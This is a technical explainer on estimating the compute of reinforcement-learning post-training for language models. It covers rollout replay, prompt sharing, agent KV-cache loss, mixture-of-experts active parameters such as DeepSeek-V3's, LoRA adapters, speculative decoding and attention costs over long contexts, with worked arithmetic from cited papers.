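Replay instead increases T_train without changing T_gen, because the policy trains on a rollout more than once. Standard GRPO uses each rollout for one update and then discards it. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store rollouts for up to 10 steps and mix some of them into later updates. They favor rollouts with large advantages, such as the only correct answer in a group of wrong ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.66 percentage points over GRPO.

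Each update drops the groups with uniform rewards, then adds one stored rollout for every two fresh ones that remain. Suppose all rollouts have the same length. If the filter removes nothing, T_train is 1.5 times T_gen, and the coefficient rises from 8 to 2 + 6 × 1.5 = 11. If the filter removes a third of the fresh rollouts, the same number of stored rollouts replaces them, and the two token counts are equal again. An outsider who knew about only the filter or only the replay would get T_train wrong. Replay need not add a pass to compute the old policy's probabilities, because Yoo and colleagues store these with each rollout.

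Some generation can also happen before the run begins. On very hard problems, the policy almost never finds a correct answer, so RL has nothing to reinforce. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions by sampling from the starting model until it solved each problem once. During the run, they gave the policy the first 40 to 80% of a solution and had it write the rest. They also had it attempt the original problems without help.

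If the model solves a problem with probability p, finding one correct solution takes 1/p attempts on average. Setlur and colleagues used 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. If the success rate were 1 in 1,000 and each attempt took 6,000 tokens, collecting one solution per problem would take 6 billion tokens, more than the whole 1,000-step run in the opening example. A recipe that begins with "a dataset of 1,000 correct solutions" would leave out all of these tokens.

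Setlur and colleagues' method reached the same training reward as the best alternative with about half the compute, even when the sampling is counted. On average, it generated less than half as many tokens per batch as standard RL, partly because the policy had less left to generate.

The estimate also depends on which model produced the solutions. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained the Llama model on partial solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the compute used for sampling depended on Qwen's size. When the solutions come from an earlier RL run, an estimate for that run may already count them.

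The software excludes the borrowed part of a solution from the training objective, so the policy does not learn to imitate it. This usually doesn't save operations. The tokens that the policy wrote depend on the borrowed ones, so the trainer has to run both through the forward pass, and ordinary software also runs both through the backward pass. An estimator should therefore count the borrowed tokens in T_train, along with prompts and tool results, which developers also exclude from the objective.

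### Prompts

All samples in a group begin with the same prompt. Inference software can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every sample. Training software usually treats each sample as a separate sequence and processes the prompt again each time.

With short prompts, this hardly matters. For a prompt of 500 tokens and 16 responses of 5,000 tokens each, the policy processes 80,500 tokens in generation and 88,000 in training. With long prompts, it can determine the estimate. Suppose that the policy answers questions about an 8,000-token document in 500 tokens, again with 16 samples:

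| How the software handles the prompt | T_gen | T_train | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it in generation and training | 136,000 | 136,000 | 1,088,000 N |
| Shares it in generation only | 16,000 | 136,000 | 848,000 N |
| Shares it in both | 16,000 | 16,000 | 128,000 N |

The product at the start of the section counts only responses, so it would give 8,000 tokens and 64,000 N operations. The middle case, which is the usual one, takes 13 times as many operations. Its T_train is more than eight times T_gen, even though the policy discards and replays nothing. Developers can share the prompt in training too, by placing it once before all 16 responses and preventing the tokens in each response from attending to the other responses. Compared with the middle case, this cuts the operations by 85% without changing the model, the data or the algorithm.

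### Agent rollouts with many turns

In each turn of an agent rollout, the policy writes some reasoning and a command, a tool runs the command, and the policy reads the result before it continues. *Divergent Paths* puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. Tool results, which the policy reads but doesn't write, can make up most of these tokens.

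Before each new turn, the policy also needs access to all the earlier text. The KV cache stores the attention keys and values for that text. If the cache is kept while the tool runs, the policy processes only the new tool result and then continues writing. Otherwise, it has to process the whole history again.

Suppose a 20-turn rollout starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. In each turn, the policy writes 300 tokens and the tool returns 700, but the rollout ends before the policy reads the last result.

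With the cache, the policy processes each token once:

4,000 + (20 × 300) + (19 × 700) = 23,300 tokens

Without it, the policy reads the full history at the start of every turn. The history is 4,000 tokens long in the first turn and grows by 1,000 per turn, to 23,000 in the last. Adding the 300 tokens that the policy writes each time gives

(20 × 4,300) + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 276,000 tokens

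Losing the cache therefore multiplies generation by 12. The factor grows with the number of turns, because the repeated reading increases roughly with the square of that number. With 40 turns, the policy would process 43,300 tokens with the cache and 952,000 without it, which is 22 times as many. (Attention adds further work for long histories, which these counts leave out.)

Training doesn't repeat this work, because the trainer can process the finished rollout as one sequence of 23,300 tokens. With the cache, generating the 20-turn rollout and training on it takes 186,400 N operations, a quarter of them in generation. Without the cache, the total is 691,800 N, and generation accounts for 80%. An outsider who counted only the 6,000 tokens that the policy wrote would get 48,000 N, which is too low by a factor of 4 with the cache and 14 without it.

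A rollout can lose its cache when it waits for a slow tool, because the software may delete the cache to free memory for other rollouts or send the next turn to a different chip. Editing the history, for example by removing old reasoning, also makes the cache useless from the edit onwards. Edits can raise T_train too, because if the turns no longer form one continuous text, the trainer may have to process them as separate sequences that repeat much of the history.

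Even if the software loses the cache before only one turn in ten, the policy processes an average of about 48,600 tokens in the 20-turn rollout, twice as many as with a perfect cache. A recipe for agent training that gives only the length of the finished rollouts leaves the generation term uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

### A measured agent run

*Divergent Paths* reports both token counts for a run of this kind. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 8.19 billion parameters, acts as a customer service agent for a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and calls functions for up to 100 turns, writing at most 2,048 tokens in each. The baseline trains with ordinary GRPO.

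The training logs record T_gen for every rollout, including those that the policy never trains on. T_train covers only groups with mixed rewards. Of the 20 groups in a batch, between 8 and 20 pass this filter, and the researchers counted the tokens in them with the policy's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Over the 50 batches, T_gen was 2.49 billion tokens and T_train was 0.108 billion. The operations follow from these counts:

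- Generation: 2 × (8.19 × 10^9) × (2.49 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP
- Training: 6 × (8.19 × 10^9) × (0.108 × 10^9) ≈ 0.5 × 10^19 FLOP

These are the 89% and 11% shares given earlier. The token counts give 23 generation tokens per trained token, rather than the 24 implied by the rounded shares. The count excludes the language model that plays the customer.

In a single-turn run that trains once on everything it generates, generation takes 25% of the operations and training takes 75%. If the policy processes r tokens during generation for each token it trains on, and makes no extra passes, generation takes r ÷ (r + 3) of the operations. Generation and training take equal shares when r is 3.

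The group filter explains only a small part of the ratio of 23. If only 8 of 20 groups survived in every batch, the filter would account for a factor of 2.5, leaving a factor of at least 9, assuming the surviving rollouts were about as long as the others. The rest most likely comes from reading the history repeatedly. T_gen is about 156,000 tokens per rollout, while the rollouts in T_train average between 7,000 and 17,000 tokens, depending on how many groups survived. The 20-turn example without a cache has a ratio of 12, which is consistent with the remaining factor.

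The number of operations depends on whether the logs counted cached tokens as input. Some software logs the full history as input in every turn, even when most of it comes from the cache. If that happened here, the policy performed far fewer operations than the published figure. With a perfect cache, r would be between 1 and 2.5, generation would take 25 to 45% of the operations, and the run's total would be a fifth to a seventh of the published 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The 89% figure is sound for a system that recomputes the history, but it is not a suitable default for agent training in general.

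Running time cannot replace token counts in a compute estimate. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues found that generation took 70 to 80% of the time in typical post-training runs, including single-turn ones. On one training trace with a 32-billion-parameter model, chips spent an average of half their time waiting for the slowest group of rollouts to finish. Generation can therefore take three quarters of a run's time but account for only a quarter of its operations.

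The main experiment in *Divergent Paths* shows how much T_gen can vary under the same batch settings. A small model compares each unfinished rollout with earlier successes and failures on the same task, taken either from the same run or from rollouts that another model produced beforehand. When its predicted probability of either success or failure rises above a threshold, the system stops the rollout and uses the predicted outcome as the reward. All versions in the table start 50 × 20 × 16 = 16,000 rollouts.

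| Version | T_gen (billions) | T_train (billions) | Ratio | Operations saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 2.49 | 0.108 | 23 | – | 35.0% |
| Threshold 0.8, examples from the same run | 2.15 | 0.103 | 21 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, examples collected beforehand | 1.25 | 0.067 | 19 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Threshold 0.7, examples collected beforehand | 0.85 | 0.055 | 15 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

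Before training, the model solved 20.8% of the test tasks, so the last version lost nearly half of the improvement. The savings include a generous allowance for the model that reads the unfinished rollouts. They leave out the compute for generating the 16 examples per task collected beforehand, whereas Setlur and colleagues count such sampling in their own method's compute. The number of steps, tasks and samples is the same in every row, yet T_gen differs by a factor of almost three.

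## Which parameters count when only part of the model runs or is trained?

Every policy term in the extended rule contains N, so an error in N multiplies the policy's estimated compute by the same factor. In a dense model, N is close to the parameter count in the model's name. But many large models run only a small part of the network for each token. Developers can also train a small set of added parameters while leaving the rest unchanged, or speed up generation by having the policy check tokens drafted by another model.

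### How a mixture of experts works

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's version. In each layer of this kind, the router scores 256 experts by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert. The 8 experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. One additional shared expert processes every token.

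The other 248 experts perform no operations for that token and receive no gradient from it, so the active parameter count applies to both the forward and backward passes. A large batch may use nearly all the experts, since different tokens go to different experts, but the number of operations per token stays the same.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take and drop the excess, so they perform fewer operations than the active parameter count implies. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router after every training step so that it chooses overloaded experts less often, and reports that its model dropped no tokens in training or in use.

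### DeepSeek-V3 from its configuration

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each token's vector has 7,168 entries, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 entries:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters per expert

With 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, the model stores about 654 billion parameters in routed experts alone. Epoch AI used the same multiplication to check DeepSeek's published total. A token passes through 8 of the 256, which hold 20.4 billion parameters across the 58 layers. The sizes of the other matrices give the remaining rows, in billions of parameters:

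| Part of the model | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention matrices | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward blocks of the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output layer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding | 0.9 | 0 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

DeepSeek rounds the active parameter count to 37 billion. Using the total parameter count instead would make every estimate 18 times too high. For example, pre-training compute would come out at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24. For a single epoch, no choice of per-token coefficient could cause an error this large.

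DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which is too few for a compute estimate that counts 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI calculates that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed if 37 billion parameters are counted. Counting 671 billion would mean they ran at more than four times their peak, which is impossible.

The total is also misleading when comparing models. DeepSeek-V3 stores 1.7 times as many parameters as Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses about an eleventh as many per token. Some developers put both counts in the model's name. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. If a recipe described it only as "a 30B model", a reader could overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

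### Embeddings, the output layer and the router

The input embedding is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. N excludes this table because the chip only looks up a row. Epoch AI's count for the 2017 transformer also excludes it.

The output layer has a matrix the same size as the input embedding table, but the chip multiplies the whole matrix by the token's final vector to score every possible next token. For DeepSeek-V3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this takes 0.9 billion multiplications, so the output layer belongs in N. If a model uses one table for both input and output, the table counts once, because of the multiplication at the output.

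The routers also multiply, but their 0.1 billion parameters are only 0.3% of the active count. Leaving them out makes no practical difference.

These conventions are easy to mix up, even in DeepSeek's own documentation. Its description of the weight files gave 36.6 billion active parameters, including the output layer, which matches the table. A proposed edit changed this to 36.7 billion, including both the output layer and the input embedding, but adding the embedding's 0.9 billion should have given 37.5 billion.

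For a model of this size, the choice changes the estimate by at most 2.5%. Embeddings matter much more in small models, where they make up a larger share of the parameters. In the original 2017 transformer, the embedding tables hold 62 million of 213 million parameters, and including them would raise the compute estimate by nearly 40%.

### Two compute ratios for the same pair of models

The choice can also change a study's conclusion. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) tested whether larger models gain more from RL by training four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 with GRPO to act as sellers in simulated contract negotiations. With the same learning rate for every size, the gain in score rose from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest.

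The larger models also received more compute, because every model trained for the same number of steps with 128 negotiations per step. Tabacof and Joglekar estimate compute with the extended rule, without extra passes. Token counts were similar across sizes, so the ratio between two models' compute is roughly the ratio between their values of N.

All four models are dense, but the two smallest have a separate embedding table for each layer. The smallest stores 5.1 billion parameters, of which the 2.3 billion outside these tables are called "effective". The largest has 30.7 billion parameters by either count. The estimated compute for one training step of the largest model is therefore 13.3 times that of the smallest if we count effective parameters, and 6.0 times if we count all parameters.

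Tabacof and Joglekar report both ratios as bounds on the true value. They reason that the forward and backward passes depend mainly on the effective parameters, while the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, works on all of them. But for a count of operations, the true ratio should be very close to 13.3, because the optimizer adds so few. Even if each negotiation had only 1,000 tokens, a step would train on 128,000 tokens, which takes 768,000 operations per effective parameter. A common optimizer such as Adam needs at most a few dozen operations per parameter per step.

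The 13.3 is still approximate because the negotiations differed in length. Tabacof and Joglekar estimate that token counts differ by up to about 30% as a result, much less than the factor of 2.2 between the two conventions. A reader given only "5.1 billion parameters" for the smallest model would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.2, so a recipe has to state what its parameter count includes.

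### Adapters

Developers can also train a model without changing its original weights. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A, which form the adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have only 131,000 entries.

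Training adapters on a frozen model takes about 4N operations per token, compared with 6N for an ordinary update, even if the adapters hold under 1% of the parameters. Every token still has to pass through the frozen weights, which takes 2N operations. The backward pass takes another 2N because it has to carry gradients through those weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Training adapters omits only the 2N operations that an ordinary update uses to compute gradients for the frozen weights themselves.

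Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from that AI company, derives the same saving for a single matrix and puts the cost at slightly more than two thirds of a full update. The small excess comes from the adapter itself, which needs forward and backward passes of its own. If N_a is the number of active adapter parameters,

update with an adapter ≈ 4N + 6N_a FLOP per token

For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on all layers has 0.70 billion parameters. The update then takes 4 × 8 + 6 × 0.7 = 36.2 billion operations per token, or about 4.5N. At rank 1, the adapter has about 3 million parameters and adds too few operations to change the rounded total.

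Training a small adapter doesn't reduce the compute needed for generation, because the policy still uses all its active parameters to generate each token. For one epoch of GRPO, the total falls from 8N to 6N operations per token without extra passes, and from 12N to 10N with both a reference model and recomputed probabilities. The frozen weights can serve as the reference model when the adapter is switched off. This saves the memory for a second copy, but the reference pass still takes 2N operations per token.

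Adapters are a realistic choice for RL. Thinking Machines found that they matched full training on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. Its explanation is that RL gives the model very little information per rollout. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt provides one bit (correct or incorrect), the run provides about 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million adapter parameters can store. The result covers models of about 8 billion parameters and one kind of task, but it means an outsider cannot assume that a developer trained all the weights.

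A paper's compute figure may not account for adapters even when the paper reports using them. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter web agent with rank-16 adapters. They count 6N operations per token for training methods without a reference model and 8N for one with it, reasoning that both passes still involve the full weights. This is right for the forward pass and half of the backward pass, but the other half computes weight gradients, which the frozen weights don't need. The coefficients should be about 4 and 6, so the published figures are up to 50% too high. Their main result, a 52% average reduction in training compute, would change little because all the methods they compare use adapters.

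### Guesses that the policy checks

In speculative decoding, the policy checks guesses at upcoming tokens, which changes how often it runs but not how many parameters it uses. The guesses can come from a small draft model, an extra prediction head attached to the policy, or a lookup of what followed the same words earlier. The extra compute depends on how many guesses the policy checks at once and how many it accepts.

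Suppose each round has γ guesses and the policy accepts each with probability α, provided it has accepted those before it. The policy processes γ + 1 tokens per round: the last token of the existing text and the γ guesses. It always produces one token of its own, either a replacement for the first rejected guess or the token after the last accepted one. The first guess adds a token with probability α, the second with probability α², and so on, so a round yields an average of

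1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

Dividing the tokens processed by the tokens produced gives the number of forward passes per token of finished text:

passes per token = (γ + 1) × (1 − α) ÷ (1 − α^(γ+1))

With four guesses per round and an acceptance rate of 80%, each round yields an average of 3.36 tokens while the policy processes 5, which is 1.49 passes per generated token. This raises generation from 2N to about 3N operations per token, and the per-token coefficient from 8 to 9. With eight guesses at the same acceptance rate, the policy would make 2.08 passes per token.

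The draft model adds little compute. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues tested draft models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for a policy with 32 billion. In the four-guess example, the smaller draft model would add about 2% of a policy forward pass per token.

Developers accept the extra operations because a chip that generates one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory. If it has spare arithmetic capacity, checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one. The chip has little spare capacity with 128 rollouts per worker, a common setting in the production jobs that Cheng, Zhou and colleagues examined. In their test at that batch size, ordinary speculative decoding either failed to speed up generation or slowed it. Their own system lets the draft model keep guessing while the policy is still checking, which discards more guesses but keeps the policy's chips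 busier.

DeepSeek-V3 has an extra prediction head that guesses one token ahead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an acceptance rate of 85 to 90% and a 1.8-fold gain in generation speed. With one guess, the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1 + α), which gives 1.05 to 1.08 passes per token. The head uses 1.5 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek's original documentation, which adds about 4% of a forward pass each time it runs. Generation therefore takes roughly a tenth more operations, and a total of 8N per token rises by only 2 to 3%.

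The acceptance rate could be lower during an RL run than for a finished model, because the policy changes after every update and a fixed draft model or head may predict it less and less well. Retraining the head along with the policy could prevent this, using up to about 4% as much compute as the policy update. For a finished run, the acceptance rate could be calculated from the inference software's counts of proposed and accepted tokens instead of assumed. A recipe for a planned run can state the number of guesses per round, but the acceptance rate, like the mean response length, has to be forecast.

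## When does attention over long contexts change the estimate?

The estimate of 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, because they use no parameters. These comparisons add a few percent to the compute for short texts, but in a long rollout they can take more compute than everything else combined. The context length at which they match the parameter compute varies greatly between models. During generation, it is about 53,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B and about 4,300 for DeepSeek-V3.

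### The missing term

In each attention layer, the model uses parameter matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token, so 2N includes the compute for that step. The model then multiplies the new token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those weights.

Most models split this work among attention heads, each with its own short vectors. If a head's vectors have 128 entries, one score takes 128 multiplications and 128 additions, and adding one weighted value takes the same again. That is 512 FLOP per head for each earlier token, or four times the head size. Over the whole model, each new token therefore costs

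a ≈ 4 × layers × attention width

operations for every earlier token, where attention width is the number of heads times the head size. (Turning scores into weights takes comparatively few operations, and most counts ignore it.)

A token at position t costs a × t for attention and 2N for the parameters. The two are equal at the crossover position

t* = 2N ÷ a

In a standard transformer, N is about 12 × layers × width², so t* is about six times the width. Wider models reach t* at longer contexts because parameter count grows with the square of the width, while attention compute grows only in proportion to the width.

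Most tokens in a sequence come before its end and have fewer tokens to look back on. A sequence of S tokens contains about S²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one, so a forward pass over all of it takes

2N × S + a × S²/2

Over a sequence of S tokens, attention adds S/(2t*) times the parameter work, so the two are equal when the sequence is 2t* tokens long, twice the crossover position. Training has the same crossover if it uses the same attention method, because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass in both attention and the matrices. Training therefore takes 3a operations per pair in attention and 6N per token in the matrices.

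### Conventions that differ by a factor of two

Published formulas differ in whether they average over positions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts a forward pass at 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width per token, where the second term matches the average. *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on retrieval from long contexts, uses 2 × layers × width × S² for reading a whole context of length S, and 4 × layers × width per earlier token for each token generated afterwards. The two *UNREAL* formulas are consistent, since adding up the second over all positions gives the first.

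*MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training large models on a single chip, adds 12 × layers × width × S² to 6ND. The averaged count for training has a 6 in place of the 12. MegaTrain's formula is larger because, like Epoch AI's table of layer compute, it counts attention between every token and the full sequence, including later tokens that a language model masks. This is correct for the encoder of the 2017 transformer, where tokens attend in both directions, but it doubles the attention term for a model that generates text from left to right. Some software computes all S² token pairs and then masks half of them, but the attention software in common use skips most of the masked half.

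Whether attention is averaged over token positions can change a reported chip speed as well as a compute estimate. At a context of 512,000 tokens, *MegaTrain* reports 407 trillion operations per second. The step times for its two longest contexts imply that attention makes up about 93% of the operations in that figure. Averaging over positions would lower the speed to about 217 trillion. An inspector who compared a recipe counted one way with a speed counted the other way would find a large discrepancy caused only by the difference in counting.

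Papers also count multiply-adds differently. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also has a term of 2 × layers × width × S², but it counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, so its coefficient in FLOP is 4, twice that of *UNREAL*. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a safer convention. It multiplies 4 × heads × head size by the actual number of query–key pairs in each full-attention layer, so readers don't have to guess whether the formula includes an average.

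### Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of size 128, for an attention width of 8,192. Each pair of tokens takes 4 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6 million FLOP. Without the input embedding the model has about 69.5 billion parameters, so

t* = (2 × 69.5 × 10^9) ÷ (2.62 × 10^6) ≈ 53,000 tokens

Epoch AI gives the rounded figure of 50,000. In this model, groups of eight heads share keys and values. This shrinks the cache but doesn't change the number of operations, because every head still computes its own scores.

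DeepSeek-V3 needs two calculations because it compresses its keys and values. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each of the model's 61 layers has 128 heads. For each token, a layer stores a 512-entry vector from which it can reconstruct the keys and values of all heads. It also stores 64 entries that encode the token's position.

In training, the software reconstructs the full key and value vectors. Each head then has a key of 192 entries (128 of its own and the 64 for position) and a value of 128. One query-key pair takes 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) = 81,920 FLOP per layer, or 5.0 million across all layers. With 36.6 billion active parameters, the crossover is at about 14,600 tokens.

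During generation, reconstructing every earlier token's keys and values for each new token would take far too many operations, and storing the reconstructed vectors would take 57 times as much memory as storing the compressed ones. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can generate text, describes how to avoid both. The software merges the reconstruction matrices into the matrices that produce queries and outputs, so each head works directly on the compressed vectors. These are longer than a single head's own key and value, with 576 entries for the score and 512 for the weighted sum. Each pair of tokens therefore takes 278,528 FLOP per layer, or 17.0 million across all layers, and the crossover moves to about 4,300 tokens. Epoch AI puts it at around 5,000.

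The compressed method therefore uses 3.4 times as many attention operations but needs a much smaller cache. This trade-off doesn't help in training, which processes all tokens of a rollout together, so it reconstructs each key once and uses it for every later query. The reconstruction matrices are part of N and take the same amount of compute under both methods.

The table gives the per-token coefficient for GRPO with one epoch and no extra passes. Without attention, this coefficient is 8. The values apply when all rollouts have the same length, including their prompts.

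| Rollout length (tokens) | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| 16,000 | 9.2 | 15 |
| 64,000 | 12.8 | 36 |
| 128,000 | 17.7 | 64 |

For DeepSeek-V3 at 128,000 tokens, the usual estimate of 8N operations per token would omit seven eighths of the operations. Generation's share of the total also rises, from a quarter in very short rollouts to half.

The crossover comes early in large part because of sparse experts. A mixture of experts reduces the number of parameters each token uses, but every token still attends to all earlier ones. If DeepSeek-V3 used all of its 671 billion parameters for each token, its training crossover would be near 270,000 tokens instead of 14,600. The configuration files of two Qwen models show the same effect, with a crossover at roughly 8,000 tokens for the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and roughly 30,000 for the dense Qwen3-32B.

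Two published figures support the training count. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports that attention accounts for 69% of all operations for sequences of 64,000 tokens and 10 to 15% for short ones. The averaged formula for DeepSeek-V3 gives 69% at 64,000 tokens and 12% at 4,000.

DeepSeek's own chip-hours are the other check. After pre-training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek trained the model for 1,000 steps at 32,000 tokens and 1,000 steps at 128,000. Each phase processed about 63 billion tokens, so 6ND gives the same compute for both. With attention included, the 128,000-token phase takes 2.6 times as many operations as the 32,000-token phase. The two phases together used 119,000 chip-hours, 5.3 times as many as pre-training used for the same number of tokens. The attention term accounts for a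 factor of 3.3. Much of the rest is probably because DeepSeek ran most matrix multiplications in 8-bit precision but ran attention in a higher precision, which is slower on these chips.

Even in pre-training, with sequences of 4,000 tokens, attention adds 14% to 6ND for this model, which raises the estimate from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This correction also applies to short documents, because DeepSeek packed several into each sequence and let tokens attend across document boundaries.

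Running time is a poor guide to the crossover. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) timed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and found that attention took half of the time at a context of only 8,000 tokens. The crossover by operation count is above 30,000 tokens for both sizes of that model. Attention reads a large cache from memory and does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so its share of the time can be much larger than its share of the operations.

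### Designs that avoid the quadratic growth

GPT-OSS reaches its crossover relatively late for a sparse model because half of its layers use a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the most recent 128 tokens. Once a sequence is longer than the window, each further token requires the same compute in those layers, so only the other half of the layers contribute to a.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, meant for contexts of a million tokens. Its larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind merges every 4 tokens into a compressed entry. A small component called an indexer scores all the entries, and the full attention heads attend to only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also attend to a window of the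 last 128 tokens.

The compute for this attention still grows with the context, but slowly. The published configuration implies that each earlier token adds about 0.19 million FLOP per generated token, most of it in the indexer, compared with 17 million in DeepSeek-V3. The selected entries and the windows add a nearly fixed 10 billion FLOP per generated token, about a tenth of the parameter work. Attention equals the parameter work at a context of roughly 470,000 tokens. Over a rollout of 100,000 tokens, attention adds about 20% to the parameter work, whereas in DeepSeek-V3 it multiplies the compute for generation by more than 12.

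DeepSeek reports that at a context length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 10%. These figures adjust for number precision. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the savings over full attention are larger.

A model may not use its final attention design throughout training. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention when it raised the sequence length to 64,000. It kept V4-Pro on dense attention for longer. Assuming sparse attention from the start would undercount the compute of the early stage, but only slightly, because the sequences were short.

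Linear attention removes the growing cache entirely. The model summarises all earlier text in a state of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the cost per token doesn't depend on the token's position. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) compared standard attention with two designs of this type on documents of 65,536 tokens. One of them, power attention, has a larger state than ordinary linear attention. With the same compute, it completed many more training steps than standard attention and reached better results. According to the paper, standard attention should still overtake power attention with enough compute, because standard attention's memory of the text is not limited to a fixed state.

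Developers often combine linear-attention layers with a few full-attention ones. If one layer in four has full attention, a falls to a quarter and the crossover context length quadruples, provided N stays the same. The estimate also needs a separate term for the linear-attention layers, proportional to the number of tokens. A recipe therefore has to list the type of each layer and any window sizes, compression rates and selection limits, not just the name of the model family.

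### Why the mean length is not enough

The token counts in the extended rule depend only on the mean rollout length, but the compute for full attention depends on the mean of the squared length, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. When the standard deviation equals the mean, the attention term is twice the value calculated from the mean length alone.

Suppose 90% of an agent's rollouts have 20,000 tokens and 10% have 200,000. The mean length is 38,000 tokens, and the mean of the squared lengths is 4.36 billion, three times the square of the mean. The long rollouts contain 53% of the tokens but account for 92% of the attention compute. For DeepSeek-V3, using only the mean length gives a coefficient of 25, when the correct one is 58. For Llama 3 70B, it gives 11 instead of 17.

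The spread of response lengths also matters for a published estimate. For the RL training of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, Epoch AI assumed a mean length of 4,000 tokens and counted 4 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token, half of it for attention. If every response had exactly 4,000 tokens, the average position would be 2,000 and the figure would be 2.9. A standard deviation of 4,000 tokens would raise it to 3.9. Epoch AI's figure is therefore about right if response lengths vary this widely, but too high if they are all the same.

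Lengths can also differ between the RL runs behind a single model. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context window. A single mean length for the whole programme would hide these differences.

A developer can remove this uncertainty with one more number, the sum of the squared lengths of all sequences. For a full-attention model that generates each rollout once and trains on it once by the same attention method, the missing compute is

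C_attention ≈ 2a × (sum of squared lengths)

Generation accounts for a quarter of this and training for three quarters. Each extra forward pass, for a reference model or for old probabilities, adds another a/2 times the sum. For DeepSeek-V3, the generation part uses the model's larger value of a. If a filter removes rollouts before training, the recipe should give separate sums for generation and training, since filters can remove long rollouts more often than short ones.

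The lengths have to include prompts and tool results. Each time an agent's cache is lost and the policy has to process its history again, the number of pairs grows. In the earlier 20-turn example, losing the cache before every turn would raise the number of pairs about eightfold. Packing can also add pairs. If eight rollouts of 8,000 tokens share a row of 64,000 and the software computes attention across the whole row, it performs eight times as many attention operations as it would for the rollouts separately.

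A histogram of rollout lengths is more useful than the sum of squared lengths when some layers have windows or selection limits, because the attention compute in those layers doesn't grow with the square of the length. The histogram can be coarse. Suppose each bin runs from some length to twice that length, and the developer reports the number of rollouts and tokens in each bin. The true sum of squares is then at most 12.5% above the value calculated from the mean length in each bin. Fifteen such bins cover every length from 32 tokens to a million.

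### Footnote 13 of the European guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation for some "dense large language models". According to footnote 13, the model's number of parameters should be significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, so that the compute that depends on context is negligible.

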